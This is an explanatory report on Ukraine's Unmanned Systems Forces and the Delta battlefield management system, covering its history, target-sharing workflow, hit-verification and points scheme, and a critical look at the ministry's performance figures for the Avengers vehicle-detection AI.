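# Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and the Delta battlefield management system

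## The drone forces, Delta and who runs them

Delta, the battlefield management system of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, is a shared digital map with linked tools for video, planning and messaging. When a soldier marks a Russian howitzer on it, other units with the right permissions see the mark on their own phones, tablets or laptops. Drone crews supply much of the video behind the map and attack many of the targets on it. The Unmanned Systems Forces are a branch of the Ukrainian armed forces that has existed since 2024 and fights with air, ground and sea drones. They are one of the many organisations that use Delta.

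CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a think-tank paper from the third year of the full-scale war, lists Delta's other users: the rest of the armed forces, the National Guard, the State Border Guard Service and the National Police. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces in one network.) Delta receives information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors and scouts, and centers in eight cities along the front combine it. Delta began as a map, and the other tools were added later. Drone crews use one of these tools, Mission Control, to book flights by time, place and purpose so that they do not jam each other or crowd the same radio frequencies. Crews were planning about 106,000 missions a month this way when CSIS wrote. Another tool, Vezha, gathers live drone video, and Avengers detects vehicles in it.

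Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, uses it for the time between spotting a target and hitting it. Delta's makers set out to shorten that time.

### From a volunteers' map to the ministry's system

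Sources date Delta's origins to between 2014 and 2016. Méheut and Konovalova start in 2014, when volunteers from a group called Aerorozvidka were trying out reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. The two later dates refer to the software. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says the group created an early Delta in 2015, while CSIS says Aerorozvidka's engineers started work in 2016. There is no obvious way to choose between 2015 and 2016, and a volunteer project may not have had a clear start date.

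Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, told Méheut and Konovalova that the volunteers wanted to aim artillery better than an observer with binoculars could. He said their drones found targets, but the locations had to be passed to gun crews through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. The group built a shared map on which anyone with access could mark a target. Honchar said that NATO paid for the work, hoping to steer Ukraine towards the alliance's own way of coordinating forces quickly. The Ukrainian army was less keen, and for years it mostly kept to paper maps and radios.

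Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 changed that. As Russian columns advanced on Kyiv, Honchar worked from a headquarters inside the nearly encircled city and used Delta to combine incoming reports, including tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses. Within days Ukrainian troops were hitting the weaker points of the advance, and the Russians pulled back. It is hard to judge how much Delta contributed, because the account comes from one of the system's creators and the defenders had more than a good map to rely on.

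Official acceptance took another two and a half years. The armed forces received permission to use Delta in February 2023, according to h.ua's Ukrainian news digest *Україна та Німеччина домовилися про спільний розвиток системи DELTA* (2026). Aerorozvidka handed the system to the Ministry of Defence that same year, and the whole defence sector had formally adopted it by August 2024, according to CSIS. Units still used other systems too. A ministry survey from around that time placed both Delta and Kropyva, a program that first became popular with artillery units, among the top three combat systems. The two exchanged data but were not fully integrated. By the summer of 2025, according to Méheut and Konovalova, Delta had become the military's unified battlefield management system.

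### The Unmanned Systems Forces

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate drone branch on 6 February 2024, and it formally came into being on 11 June. The navy, the air force and most ground brigades fly their own drones outside its command, so drone imagery on Delta may well come from one of their crews.

The first commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces was Colonel Vadym Sukharevsky, who had led a motorised brigade. Robert Brovdi, better known by the call sign "Madyar", replaced him on 3 June 2025. Brovdi came from the 414th, a drone unit known as "Birds of Madyar". Eight days later, five units from the state's Drone Line programme joined seven units of the branch in a single grouping, which Gwara Media's *Joint Unmanned Systems Forces group destroyed or damaged over 75000 Russian targets* put at 2.2% of Ukraine's troops. The totals Brovdi publishes are for this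 grouping. In late November 2026, anonymous Telegram channels reported that Brovdi would soon leave the post. Dmytro Lytvyn, an adviser to the president, denied it, according to 24 Канал's *Уволят ли "Мадяра" с поста командующего СБС* (2026). Brovdi was still issuing results as commander on 4 December.

The branch started with around 3,000 soldiers in June 2024. Estimates of its present size range from 40,000 to 80,000, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages officials quote for its share of the armed forces. If 40,000 people were 2.5% of the armed forces, the total would be 1.6 million, far more than Ukraine has. A size in the low tens of thousands fits the quoted percentages better.

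The best-known claim about the branch is that it has 2.5% of the armed forces' personnel but accounts for 35% of enemy targets hit. The claim appears in the headline of a June 2026 article, *Сили безпілотних систем*, from Радіо Свобода, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said the branch had struck 19,600 targets in June 2025, a third of all those hit that month. The two shares are similar, though both figures come from the Ukrainian side.

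The comparison still favours the branch. Its 2.5% are drone troops and their support, while the other 97.5% include infantry, medics, drivers and clerks, most of whom don't fly drones. Drones account for more than 90% of the enemy targets that Ukraine hits, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026). Nearly any force of drone crews would therefore look remarkable beside the army as a whole. Finding out whether Brovdi's crews are better than others would require comparing them with the drone crews of ordinary brigades, which the headline does not do.

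Brovdi's latest totals cover September to November 2026. By the force's own count, its units flew 710,564 missions in those three months, about 274,850 of them reconnaissance and the rest strikes, and hit 188,145 targets. The figures appear in h.ua's *СБС за три місяці виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій* (2026), which compiles reports by the Ukrainian outlets LB.ua and NV of a statement by Brovdi. 24 Канал's *Кожні 41 секунду* (2026) took the October results from his Telegram channel, and Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) took the monthly casualty counts from his Facebook page. Militarnyi gives 50,266 Russian soldiers killed or wounded as of the evening of 30 November, close to the 50,289 that h.ua gives four days later. But all these reports rely on Brovdi, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He says the force verified the hits in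 Delta, which is the ministry's own system.

| Period | Missions | Reconnaissance | Strike | Targets hit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days to mid-September 2025 | 402,832 | 205,122 | 197,710 | 76,859 | Gwara Media |
| October 2026 | 255,605 | about 104,100 | about 151,500 | 64,807 | 24 Канал |
| September to November 2026 | 710,564 | about 274,850 | about 435,700 | 188,145 | h.ua |

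(The October reconnaissance figure is what remains after subtracting the strikes.)

Taken at face value, the counts show that the force's work has shifted towards attack. Reconnaissance fell from half of its missions in the summer of 2025 to under two fifths by the autumn of 2026. Reconnaissance flights still rose from roughly 2,050 a day to 3,000, but strike missions rose from about 2,000 a day to 4,800. The hit counts are harder to compare because the 2025 report counts unique targets destroyed or damaged, while the 2026 report counts targets hit, which could include the same vehicle more than once. For the same reason, dividing hits by strike missions would not give a reliable success rate.

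Nearly all of this happens close to the front. The average strike in the autumn landed 3.55 km deep, although some targets lay more than 2,500 km away. Brovdi said in September that 95% of drones go to the battlefield and the rest to strikes on Russia, as Укрінформ's *«Мадяр»: 95% дронів використовують на полі бою, решту* (2026) reported. The daily work is finding and hitting targets a few kilometres away, although raids on refineries and airfields get more news coverage. A fast shared map is most useful at this short range, where a target may move within minutes.

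### The people who build Delta

The Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, part of the Ministry of Defence, builds and owns Delta. The ministry's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026) credits the center with developing Delta and omits the volunteers who wrote the first versions. CSIS says that since 2023 the center's job has been to add users, connect more sources of data and make Delta work with other systems, including those of allies. The center also sends training teams from unit to unit. Delta runs on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, and soldiers at the front mostly connect through Starlink satellite terminals.

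State ownership brought authority but also red tape. CSIS cites difficulty hiring software engineers, slow changes to regulations and security concerns about the developers, yet it judges that innovation has moved significantly faster than when Aerorozvidka ran the project alone. As evidence, it cites more than 40 new features and over 30 releases in 2022, the year before the handover. Those figures are therefore better evidence of the volunteers' speed than of the ministry's.

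Colonel Artem Martynenko oversees Delta's development for the ministry, and Serhii Zahriichuk is the center's chief technology officer. A separate AI center, set up in March 2026, handles the ministry's work on artificial intelligence. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, showed Méheut and Konovalova SPECTR, a chatbot that connects to Delta and is designed to answer commanders' questions. As of August 2026, its first trials with commanders had not yet begun.

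The defence minister ranks above them all. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom many Ukrainians associate with military technology, left that post in the summer of 2026. Protesters took to the streets, and some contrasted Fedorov's enthusiasm for drones with what they saw as Syrskyi's reluctance, according to 24 Канал's *Сирський різко відповів на закиди про дрони* (2026). By November the minister was Evgeniy Khmara, who signed Delta's first agreement with a foreign user.

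### Germany and the waiting list

Allied armies had been connecting their systems to Delta for some time before any asked to use it. In 2023 it exchanged data with 15 command systems from 10 countries in compatibility tests, and in July 2024 the ministry announced a link with TOPAZ, the Polish software that directs fire for Krab howitzers. These links let the systems exchange information but do not give a foreign army Delta itself.

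Ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia involving more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. In the simulated fighting, the drone side put two battalions out of action in a day, according to CEPA, citing the Wall Street Journal. The exercise cannot show how much of that result came from the software and how much from the experience of the specialists, who had been at war for three years. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network and that the American equivalent does not.

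Germany's army tried Delta in an exercise in October 2026, and on 18 November hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026) reported that Germany wanted to develop the system jointly with Ukraine and test it in its own forces. Six days later Khmara and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, signed a letter of intent in Berlin. Under the letter, Germany will become the first foreign country with access to Delta. It will be able to adapt the software to its own needs and help write new features, under an initiative called DELTA Lab. It also plans to support further development through a group of donor states, the IT Coalition for Ukraine.

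The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that German use of the software will involve no transfer of Ukrainian combat or other operational data and no access to it. The Bundeswehr would get the map and its tools without the Ukrainian entries, and would have to add data from its own drones and sensors. The letter is not a contract, and the two governments still have to sign a separate agreement on the practical, technical and legal terms.

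Zahriichuk says in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system* (Allison, 2026) that other countries are on a waiting list for Delta and that the first will receive it in 2027. Ukraine will not name them, but the first is presumably Germany, because the interview took place just before the Berlin signing. Under the plan, which the center calls Delta for Partners, partner states would share the source code, receive new features as Ukraine writes them and contribute their own. Ukrainian companies are due to get access first, by the end of 2026, followed by several months of testing inside Ukraine, including security testing. Even then, Zahriichuk expects the first foreign users only to try out the system, not yet to depend on it in operations.

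## How drone video becomes a shared target record

A sighting in Delta starts when the drone crew makes a booking in Mission Control, a module that looks much like a spreadsheet. Headquarters also use it to give units their zones, manage flight paths and coordinate drones with electronic warfare and air defence, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). Troops use a related tool, UA DroneID, to check whether a drone is friend or foe, so that they don't shoot down their own.

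Once the drone is up, its video goes to Vezha ("tower"). The 411th Territorial Defence battalion built the first version for its own use, and developers at the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine brought it into Delta in 2024. People in different places can watch the same stream, talk to each other and review the footage together, according to the ministry's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*. At that time, troops were using it to watch video from hundreds of drones and pick out more than 4,000 objects a day. By the summer of 2026, Delta was carrying more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

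No one can watch that much video. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Andreasen describes an operator with thirty live feeds on screen, picked by unit and area from a much larger pool. Andreasen is a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine's forces. The operator may spot a vehicle unaided, or Avengers may flag one. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, reports that Avengers analyses more than 100,000 streams a month. If that figure and the total count streams in the same way, Avengers analyses about one stream in twenty, so people probably still find many targets without an alert.

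A person labels the object only as specifically as the image allows. A blurred shape may be entered as "car" or "unknown", and a clear one as "howitzer". The user then publishes the entry to a map layer, where everyone with permission to view that layer can see it immediately. Permissions depend on a user's level of command and task. Users can filter the map to show only certain objects, such as trenches or electronic warfare stations, and set alerts for changes in a zone or to a type of object.

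The crew that found the target can now keep watching it while an analyst corrects the classification and a strike crew checks whether one of its drones is in range. Anyone with a question can write to the person who made the entry. The commander responsible for the area then chooses a weapon. Target Hub, Delta's module for planning fire missions, lets users assign a target to a unit directly on the map, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command*.

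Méheut and Konovalova watched part of this sequence in an underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment. A coloured frame on a screen marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the coordinates, which placed a diamond-shaped marker on the map where every nearby unit could see it. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and a video of the failed attack to drone teams from two other units so they could try.

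### The target record and its history

Each target record holds the object's position, the time of the sighting, an image or video, a classification and, where known, the side the object belongs to. It also holds the object's current status, earlier observations, and the name or user handle of whoever reported it. According to CSIS, Delta's developers designed the map to keep data permanently, so users can review weeks of movement.

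An officer demonstrated this to Méheut and Konovalova by clicking on a red diamond that marked a Russian howitzer. A tab opened with the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks on the gun and the units that had carried them out. A crew that reads this history before launching a drone can avoid wasting it on a gun that no longer works, or repeating an approach that has already failed. Méheut and Konovalova compare the problem to that of American troops in Afghanistan, who often repeated their predecessors' mistakes because nobody had properly passed on what those predecessors knew. The history can also reveal targets that no single crew has seen. The regiment once found a hidden artillery crew by combining scattered sightings of soldiers and equipment that meant little on their own.

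The number of entries has grown sharply. Around the end of 2024, CSIS reported more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. By the summer of 2026, troops were adding more than 8 million objects a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry's figure isn't limited to enemy objects, so the real increase in sightings may be smaller than the difference between the two figures.

### Sharing a target without passing it up the chain

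In Andreasen's account, by contrast, a US Army drone crew usually reports a target to its headquarters, where an intelligence section checks the report. The headquarters then ranks the target against others, another section assigns a weapon, and the order goes back down. People copy the same information by hand along the way. A drone crew may give the coordinates by voice and send a screenshot to a staff section, and someone then types the target into the command post's map program and again into the artillery's. Each handover may lose a detail, and the time it takes can let the vehicle drive under cover.

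With a shared record, nobody needs to retype the coordinates, and the strike crew can ask the people who saw the vehicle whether it is still moving. The crew also needs permission to fire, which Ukrainian commanders have dealt with separately by giving much of the authority to the lowest level able to act. Senior headquarters still set priorities, boundaries and restrictions, and can see what is going on, but units no longer have to wait for them before acting on a report. If a foreign army bought Delta but kept these decisions at a distant headquarters, its crews would still have to wait for approval, even with a better map.

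Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta, but his example assumes favourable conditions, with a live feed, a local commander who already has authority and an available weapon. He also reports that a platoon-sized Ukrainian group stopped an American armoured brigade in a recent exercise in Germany. As at the Hedgehog exercise in Estonia, the Ukrainians had years of combat experience as well as their software. Andreasen attributes the result mostly to how they organise and connect their crews.

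### Recording missions and checking hits

After the flight, the crew enters the result in Mission Control. The ministry dates the module to early 2026, although crews were already booking flights in it by late 2024. Presumably only its official role changed in 2026, when it replaced two paper forms that units had used to report drone missions. Units entered about 196,000 mission results a month at the start of the year and more than 1.8 million in September, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026).

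This ninefold rise is poor evidence of how much more the crews are flying. Confirmed drone hits grew by a factor of about 2.4 between January and October, so much of the rise probably came from units moving their paperwork into Delta. Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026) reports that artillery units also use the module and that air defence and army aviation are gradually joining. By 1 October Mission Control held records of almost 3.6 million reconnaissance missions and just over 3 million strikes. Reconnaissance missions therefore still outnumber strikes across all Ukrainian forces, although strikes are well ahead in the Unmanned Systems Forces.

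A unit uploads its video to Delta to have a hit confirmed, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check it. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Typically, one is from the attacking drone and cuts out on impact, and the other is from a surveillance drone that films the result. Analysts in Kyiv sort the claims into "hit" and "destroyed", one of them explained in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (summer 2025). He said artillery was the hardest to judge because Russian crews hide their guns and dig them in so well.

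The ministry announced on 19 November 2026 that Ukrainian drones had hit more than 2 million targets since the start of the year. The count covers all of Ukraine's forces. Averre gives monthly totals of about 105,800 for January and 257,264 for October. The website of the President of Ukraine lists nearly 820,000 for all of 2025. October's total averages about 8,300 hits a day. At two videos per hit, the analysts would have to watch more than 16,000 clips a day.

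A "target" in these totals can range from a quadcopter or a motorcycle to an oil refinery, and a hit doesn't have to destroy it. Ukrainian units had hit 408,000 Russian drones by late October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of the 2 million, and the ministry says the hits also killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers. A rising total therefore doesn't by itself show how much damage Russia's army has suffered.

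The Unmanned Systems Forces' own count for October was 64,807, about a quarter of all the drone hits the ministry confirmed that month. That is a large share for so small a branch, but well below the 35% its admirers quote. The branch and the ministry may count differently, and October may have been a weak month for the branch.

Brovdi says the real Russian toll is higher than the branch's count of verified losses (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). That is plausible for strikes that nobody filmed. But the count would be too high if two units claimed the same soldier, and Brave1's analysts are responsible for catching such duplicates. Brave1 also devised the points scheme that rewards hits, so its checks are not independent.

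### Points, drones and what crews report

Units earn points, called ePoints, for confirmed hits and can spend them in an online shop, Brave1 Market. They order drones, ground robots or jammers directly from manufacturers, and the state pays. The shop had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026, according to Averre. About 95% of Ukraine's drone units take part, and the deliveries supplement normal state supply, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*.

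Officials also use the points to influence which targets crews choose. In the summer of 2025, crews earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for damaging one, while the reward for an infantryman had risen from 2 points to 6. Officials doubled the reward for a soldier that autumn. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Washington Post that Russia had been pulling its vehicles back and sending small groups of infantry forward. The current values are classified, but crews earn twice as many points for Russian drone pilots as for infantrymen. The BBC's analyst said crews earned ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one.

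The main effect on Delta is that crews have a strong reason to film their strikes and upload the results. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, reports that they cannot always do so. One pilot's crew had recently hit 11 soldiers, 7 motorcycles and 3 vehicles, but it often lacked one of the two videos for such strikes, because the attack drone's picture may fail too early or the surveillance drone may be busy correcting artillery fire. Another pilot said that his unit flew 10 to 15 km behind Russian lines, where it could not confirm hits, so it earned nothing for those missions. Delta's record is therefore likely to be most complete where a second drone can easily watch, and less complete deep in the Russian rear.

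Competition can also damage the sharing that Delta depends on. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles already out of action to earn more points. The howitzer's history is supposed to prevent such wasted attacks, but it can't stop a crew that knows the vehicle is disabled and wants the points anyway. Some units also withheld intelligence from their neighbours, according to Shevko. If a crew doesn't share a target, it may be missing from other units' maps.

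It is unclear how common this is. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commanded the 429th drone regiment, blamed a minority of selfish commanders. He said that when his regiment and a National Guard brigade destroyed three vehicles together, each commander insisted that the other take the credit for a disputed one. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since begun awarding points for reconnaissance as well, according to its *Updated e-Points system*. That should give units more reason to report targets that others will strike, although they still compete over the strike itself.

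### Weak links, old entries and bad weather

A unit that loses its internet link to Delta's foreign servers loses the live map and other users' updates. Delta's mobile app works offline, but the unit's copy of the map becomes more outdated the longer it is cut off. Using Starlink for the link has made Ukraine dependent on SpaceX, a private American company. According to RBC-Ukraine, the defence ministry said in October 2026 that Starlink connections on Ukrainian drones had improved at speeds of up to 160 km/h, but that SpaceX was keeping a limit at 161 km/h.

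Andreasen writes that a stale coordinate or a weak identification can send a working drone to the wrong place. He says units should train to handle old positions, duplicate reports and conflicting classifications, as well as camouflage and decoys. He does not say how often these problems occur in Delta, but two crews that film one truck from different sides may create two entries, and the truck's history will be incomplete unless someone realises that they belong together. With more than 8 million new objects a month, there are many entries to correct and merge.

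Another danger is that someone could get into a soldier's account and see whatever its owner may see. Soldiers often use their own or donated phones. Tiered permissions limit what an intruder can see, and administrators can revoke the account. They can also wipe Delta's data from a lost phone if its owner has installed the military's device management software, which was still voluntary when CSIS wrote. An international company spent two months checking Delta, including Vezha and Avengers, against more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*. This result is reassuring about the software's design, but less so about the risk of Russian troops taking an unlocked phone from a captured soldier.

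The link to Kropyva, the artillery program, was also incomplete, at least around the end of 2024. Where the two programs could not fully exchange data, someone presumably had to copy targets from one to the other, causing the same delay that Andreasen criticises in the American system. Artillery units now record their results in Mission Control, which has narrowed the gap in reporting. It is less clear whether every gun crew can also receive its targets directly from Delta.

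Bad weather affects the cameras themselves. On 13 November 2026 Russian troops attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, two cities in the Donetsk region. The Unmanned Systems Forces' count of Russian soldiers hit fell to 437 from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. The count fell by more than a third even though the attack should have brought more soldiers into the open. Daily counts vary for other reasons, so the fog may not explain the whole drop. Fog makes it harder to film a hit as well as to find and strike a target, so part of the drop may be hits that no second camera confirmed.

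## How Avengers detects vehicles, and what its figures show

Fog hampers Avengers as well as the people watching in Vezha, because both work from the same drone video. Avengers Labs is a platform where approved companies train their own AI models on labelled battlefield images, and it does not detect anything at the front. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explained in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* in August 2026 that the center that builds Delta made both Avengers and Labs, and that the ministry trained Avengers on the images that Labs now offers to companies.

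### From labelled frames to alerts

A detector of this kind learns from video frames in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and added a class, such as "tank" or "howitzer". Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister of Ukraine, said in the Ministry of Defence's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025) that thousands of new videos arrived every day and that a dedicated team labelled them continuously. During training, the model predicts the boxes and classes for each frame. A program measures how far the predictions are from the human labels and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can usually find the same kinds of vehicle in new frames.

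Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*. They trained a small model from YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, on 1,700 drone images of military scenes with about 4,100 labels in seven classes. Training took about an hour on a single rented graphics processor. A university team could therefore use the method, and Ukraine's advantage lies mostly in its images.

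On new video, the model draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a score for how likely that class is. Software drops the boxes that score below a set threshold, and the rest go to a person as alerts. The software also has to recognise a parked truck as the same truck from one frame to the next, or the truck would set off a new alert many times a minute.

The ministry has not published the type or size of the model behind Avengers, its full list of classes, its threshold or the footage used to test it. Outsiders therefore can't repeat its measurements and have to work out what the figures mean from short press releases.

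### What the ministry's figures count

The ministry has changed what it counts from one announcement to the next:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 12,000 a week | Items of Russian equipment detected |
| 2025 | More than 50,000 a month | Video streams from fixed-wing drones |
| 2025 | 70% | Enemy vehicles and equipment; in October, "unique" pieces of equipment |
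| 2025 | 2.2 seconds | Detection time per item |
| August 2026 | More than 100,000 a month | Drone video streams that Avengers processes |
| August 2026 | 70% | "All enemy targets", by day and night |

The first figure, 12,000 detections a week, comes from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence statement *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, which NV's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024) dates to 23 September 2024. It covers fixed cameras as well as drones and probably includes repeats. A year later, the ministry announced that updates had greatly reduced false detections and repeated alerts for stationary objects. If one parked howitzer could set off several alerts in 2024, the 12,000 detections represented fewer than 12,000 vehicles. For comparison, troops using Vezha were marking about 28,000 objects a week around that time, though some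 of those may have started as Avengers alerts.

The two stream counts do not necessarily mean that the detector's workload doubled, because Myronenko's 50,000 was the number of streams that fixed-wing drones produced, and he did not say that Avengers analysed them all. UNITED24 Media's 2026 article *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* does describe the software as running on roughly 50,000 streams. The workload may have doubled within months, or the article may have reused Myronenko's earlier figure.

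The 70% figure is harder to interpret. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, which the ministry wrote for a government website in 2025, states that Avengers can "recognize and classify 70%" of enemy vehicles and equipment "in as little as 2.2 seconds". In October, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* gave 2.2 seconds as the average time. An average would normally differ from a best case, so at least one of the two is loosely worded. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) attributes the October figures to Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, who announced them on 8 October.

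The ministry defined neither number. In October it called the 70% an "accuracy rate" in identifying unique pieces of equipment. This could mean that Avengers found 70% of the vehicles in view, or that it gave the right class to 70% of those it found. The word "unique" suggests that each vehicle counted once, however many frames it appeared in. That would make the task easier, because Avengers would only have to detect a vehicle in one of those frames.

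The 2.2-second average could measure the time from when the vehicle comes into view or from when the video reaches a server. The model built by Shuvo and colleagues needed about a hundredth of a second per image. Even if Avengers is a much larger model, most of the 2.2 seconds is probably spent on steps other than running the model, such as sending the video or confirming the detection across several frames. The average also leaves out vehicles that Avengers misses, since they have no detection time.

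In August 2026 the ministry again gave a figure of 70%, but for all enemy targets, by day and night. Ten months earlier it had still been developing night detection. If the ministry took a new measurement, Avengers has improved considerably, because night video is harder to analyse and "all targets" presumably includes soldiers, who are much smaller than tanks. But the ministry may instead have repeated an old figure and described it more broadly. If Avengers analyses only about one stream in twenty, "all" also cannot mean every Russian target at the front, or even every one on Delta's video.

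### What 70% would mean for the people checking alerts

Two measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of the real targets in view that it finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets:

Recall = targets found ÷ (targets found + targets missed)

Precision = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts)

Suppose the ministry's 70% is recall and 1,000 Russian vehicles are visible in the video. Avengers would find 700 and miss 300. The number of alerts depends on precision, for which the ministry gives no figure. At 90% precision, reviewers would see about 778 alerts (700 ÷ 0.9), of which 78 would be false. At 50%, they would see 1,400, and half would be false alerts triggered by bushes, wrecks or farm machinery. A team could handle 778 alerts fairly easily, but with 1,400 it would spend as much effort on false alerts as on real vehicles, and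 might start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

Lowering the threshold raises recall because the system detects more faint or half-hidden vehicles, but it also mistakes more bushes for vehicles. The ministry could therefore have achieved part of its reduction in false detections by raising the threshold and missing more vehicles, and a single percentage doesn't show whether it did.

How much a second drone flight over the same area would raise recall depends on why Avengers missed vehicles the first time. If each miss were pure chance, the second pass would find 70% of the 300 missed vehicles, or 210 more, bringing total recall to 910 of 1,000, or 91%. But a howitzer missed because it was under a net would probably be missed again. If 200 of the 300 missed vehicles were so well hidden that Avengers would never find them, the first pass would have found 700 of the 800 findable vehicles, or 87.5%.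 At that rate, the second pass would find about 88 of the remaining 100, and total recall would rise to only 79%.

Weather can also cause repeated flights to miss the same vehicles. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of systems for detecting small drones in the sky, compared artificial images of the same scenes in clear and bad weather. Bad weather appeared to make the detectors miss drones rather than raise false alarms. Trucks on the ground are a different target, but two flights through the same snowfall would probably miss many of the same trucks. A flight on another day, from another angle or with an infrared camera would help more than an immediate repeat.

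### Camouflage, night and fog

In 2024 the ministry said further training was improving Avengers' detection of tanks camouflaged in forests. Digital State UA says Avengers can also find camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow and low light. Avengers may well find some of these vehicles, but neither source gives a detection rate, and recent research suggests it could be much lower than for vehicles in the open.

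In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University, trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers, which also hide a vehicle from sensors other than ordinary cameras. The detector's mean average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8. This score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detector finds vehicles, places boxes around them and identifies their type. It was lowest for vehicles under foliage, at 54.1, and 60.4 for those under netting.

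The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, whereas a drone's detector may miss the vehicle entirely. However, this detector had never trained on camouflage, and Avengers presumably has. When Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to some training pictures, the score rose substantially, to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even plain black bars across the training pictures raised it to 62.6, because the detector had to learn to recognise a vehicle from its visible parts.

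Avengers' steady supply of new video is therefore valuable, since annotators can add a new kind of cover to the training images once Russian crews start using it. But they can only label hidden vehicles that someone has noticed. If both the detector and the drone crew miss a well-concealed gun, it never enters the training data and doesn't count as a miss in a test, so any recall figure measured on such footage would be too high.

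Drone video also makes detection harder because vehicles look small from above and the camera's height and angle keep changing, as *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) points out. Infrared cameras help at night, but their images look very different from daylight video, so a detector needs training on them too. That may be why night detection came later.

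Shuvo and colleagues altered their drone images to imitate four conditions and trained a separate model for each. Recall ranged from 56% to 67%, and precision from 62% to 75%. Both were lowest in light fog with some blur, even though that model was trained on foggy images. The "night" images were daylight photographs tinted green, and real darkness would hide more. Given these results, 70% recall for Avengers looks believable, although the footage was different and the ministry may have measured something else.

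### Decoys and the lack of an outside test

Inflatable or wooden decoys can be mistaken for real vehicles. CSIS states that Avengers can tell them apart, but cites no test and gives no error rate. The ministry didn't mention decoys in its August 2026 release.

The ability to recognize decoys is probably not very reliable. Training it requires examples that annotators know are fake, but the best decoys fool the people watching. An infrared camera can show that a supposed tank has no warm engine, but a real tank that has been parked all night may also be cold.

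Even a good decoy detector would make serious mistakes. Suppose it classified 90% of decoys and 90% of real vehicles correctly, and the video showed 900 real vehicles and 100 decoys. It would label 90 of the decoys correctly but also label 90 real vehicles as decoys, so half of its "decoy" labels would be wrong. A crew would do better to treat such a label as a reason to look again.

No one outside the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine appears to have published a measurement of Avengers' detection performance. *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024), from NATO's communications agency (NCIA), repeats the figure of 12,000 a week without testing it. According to the ministry, the independent assessment that included Avengers examined cybersecurity.

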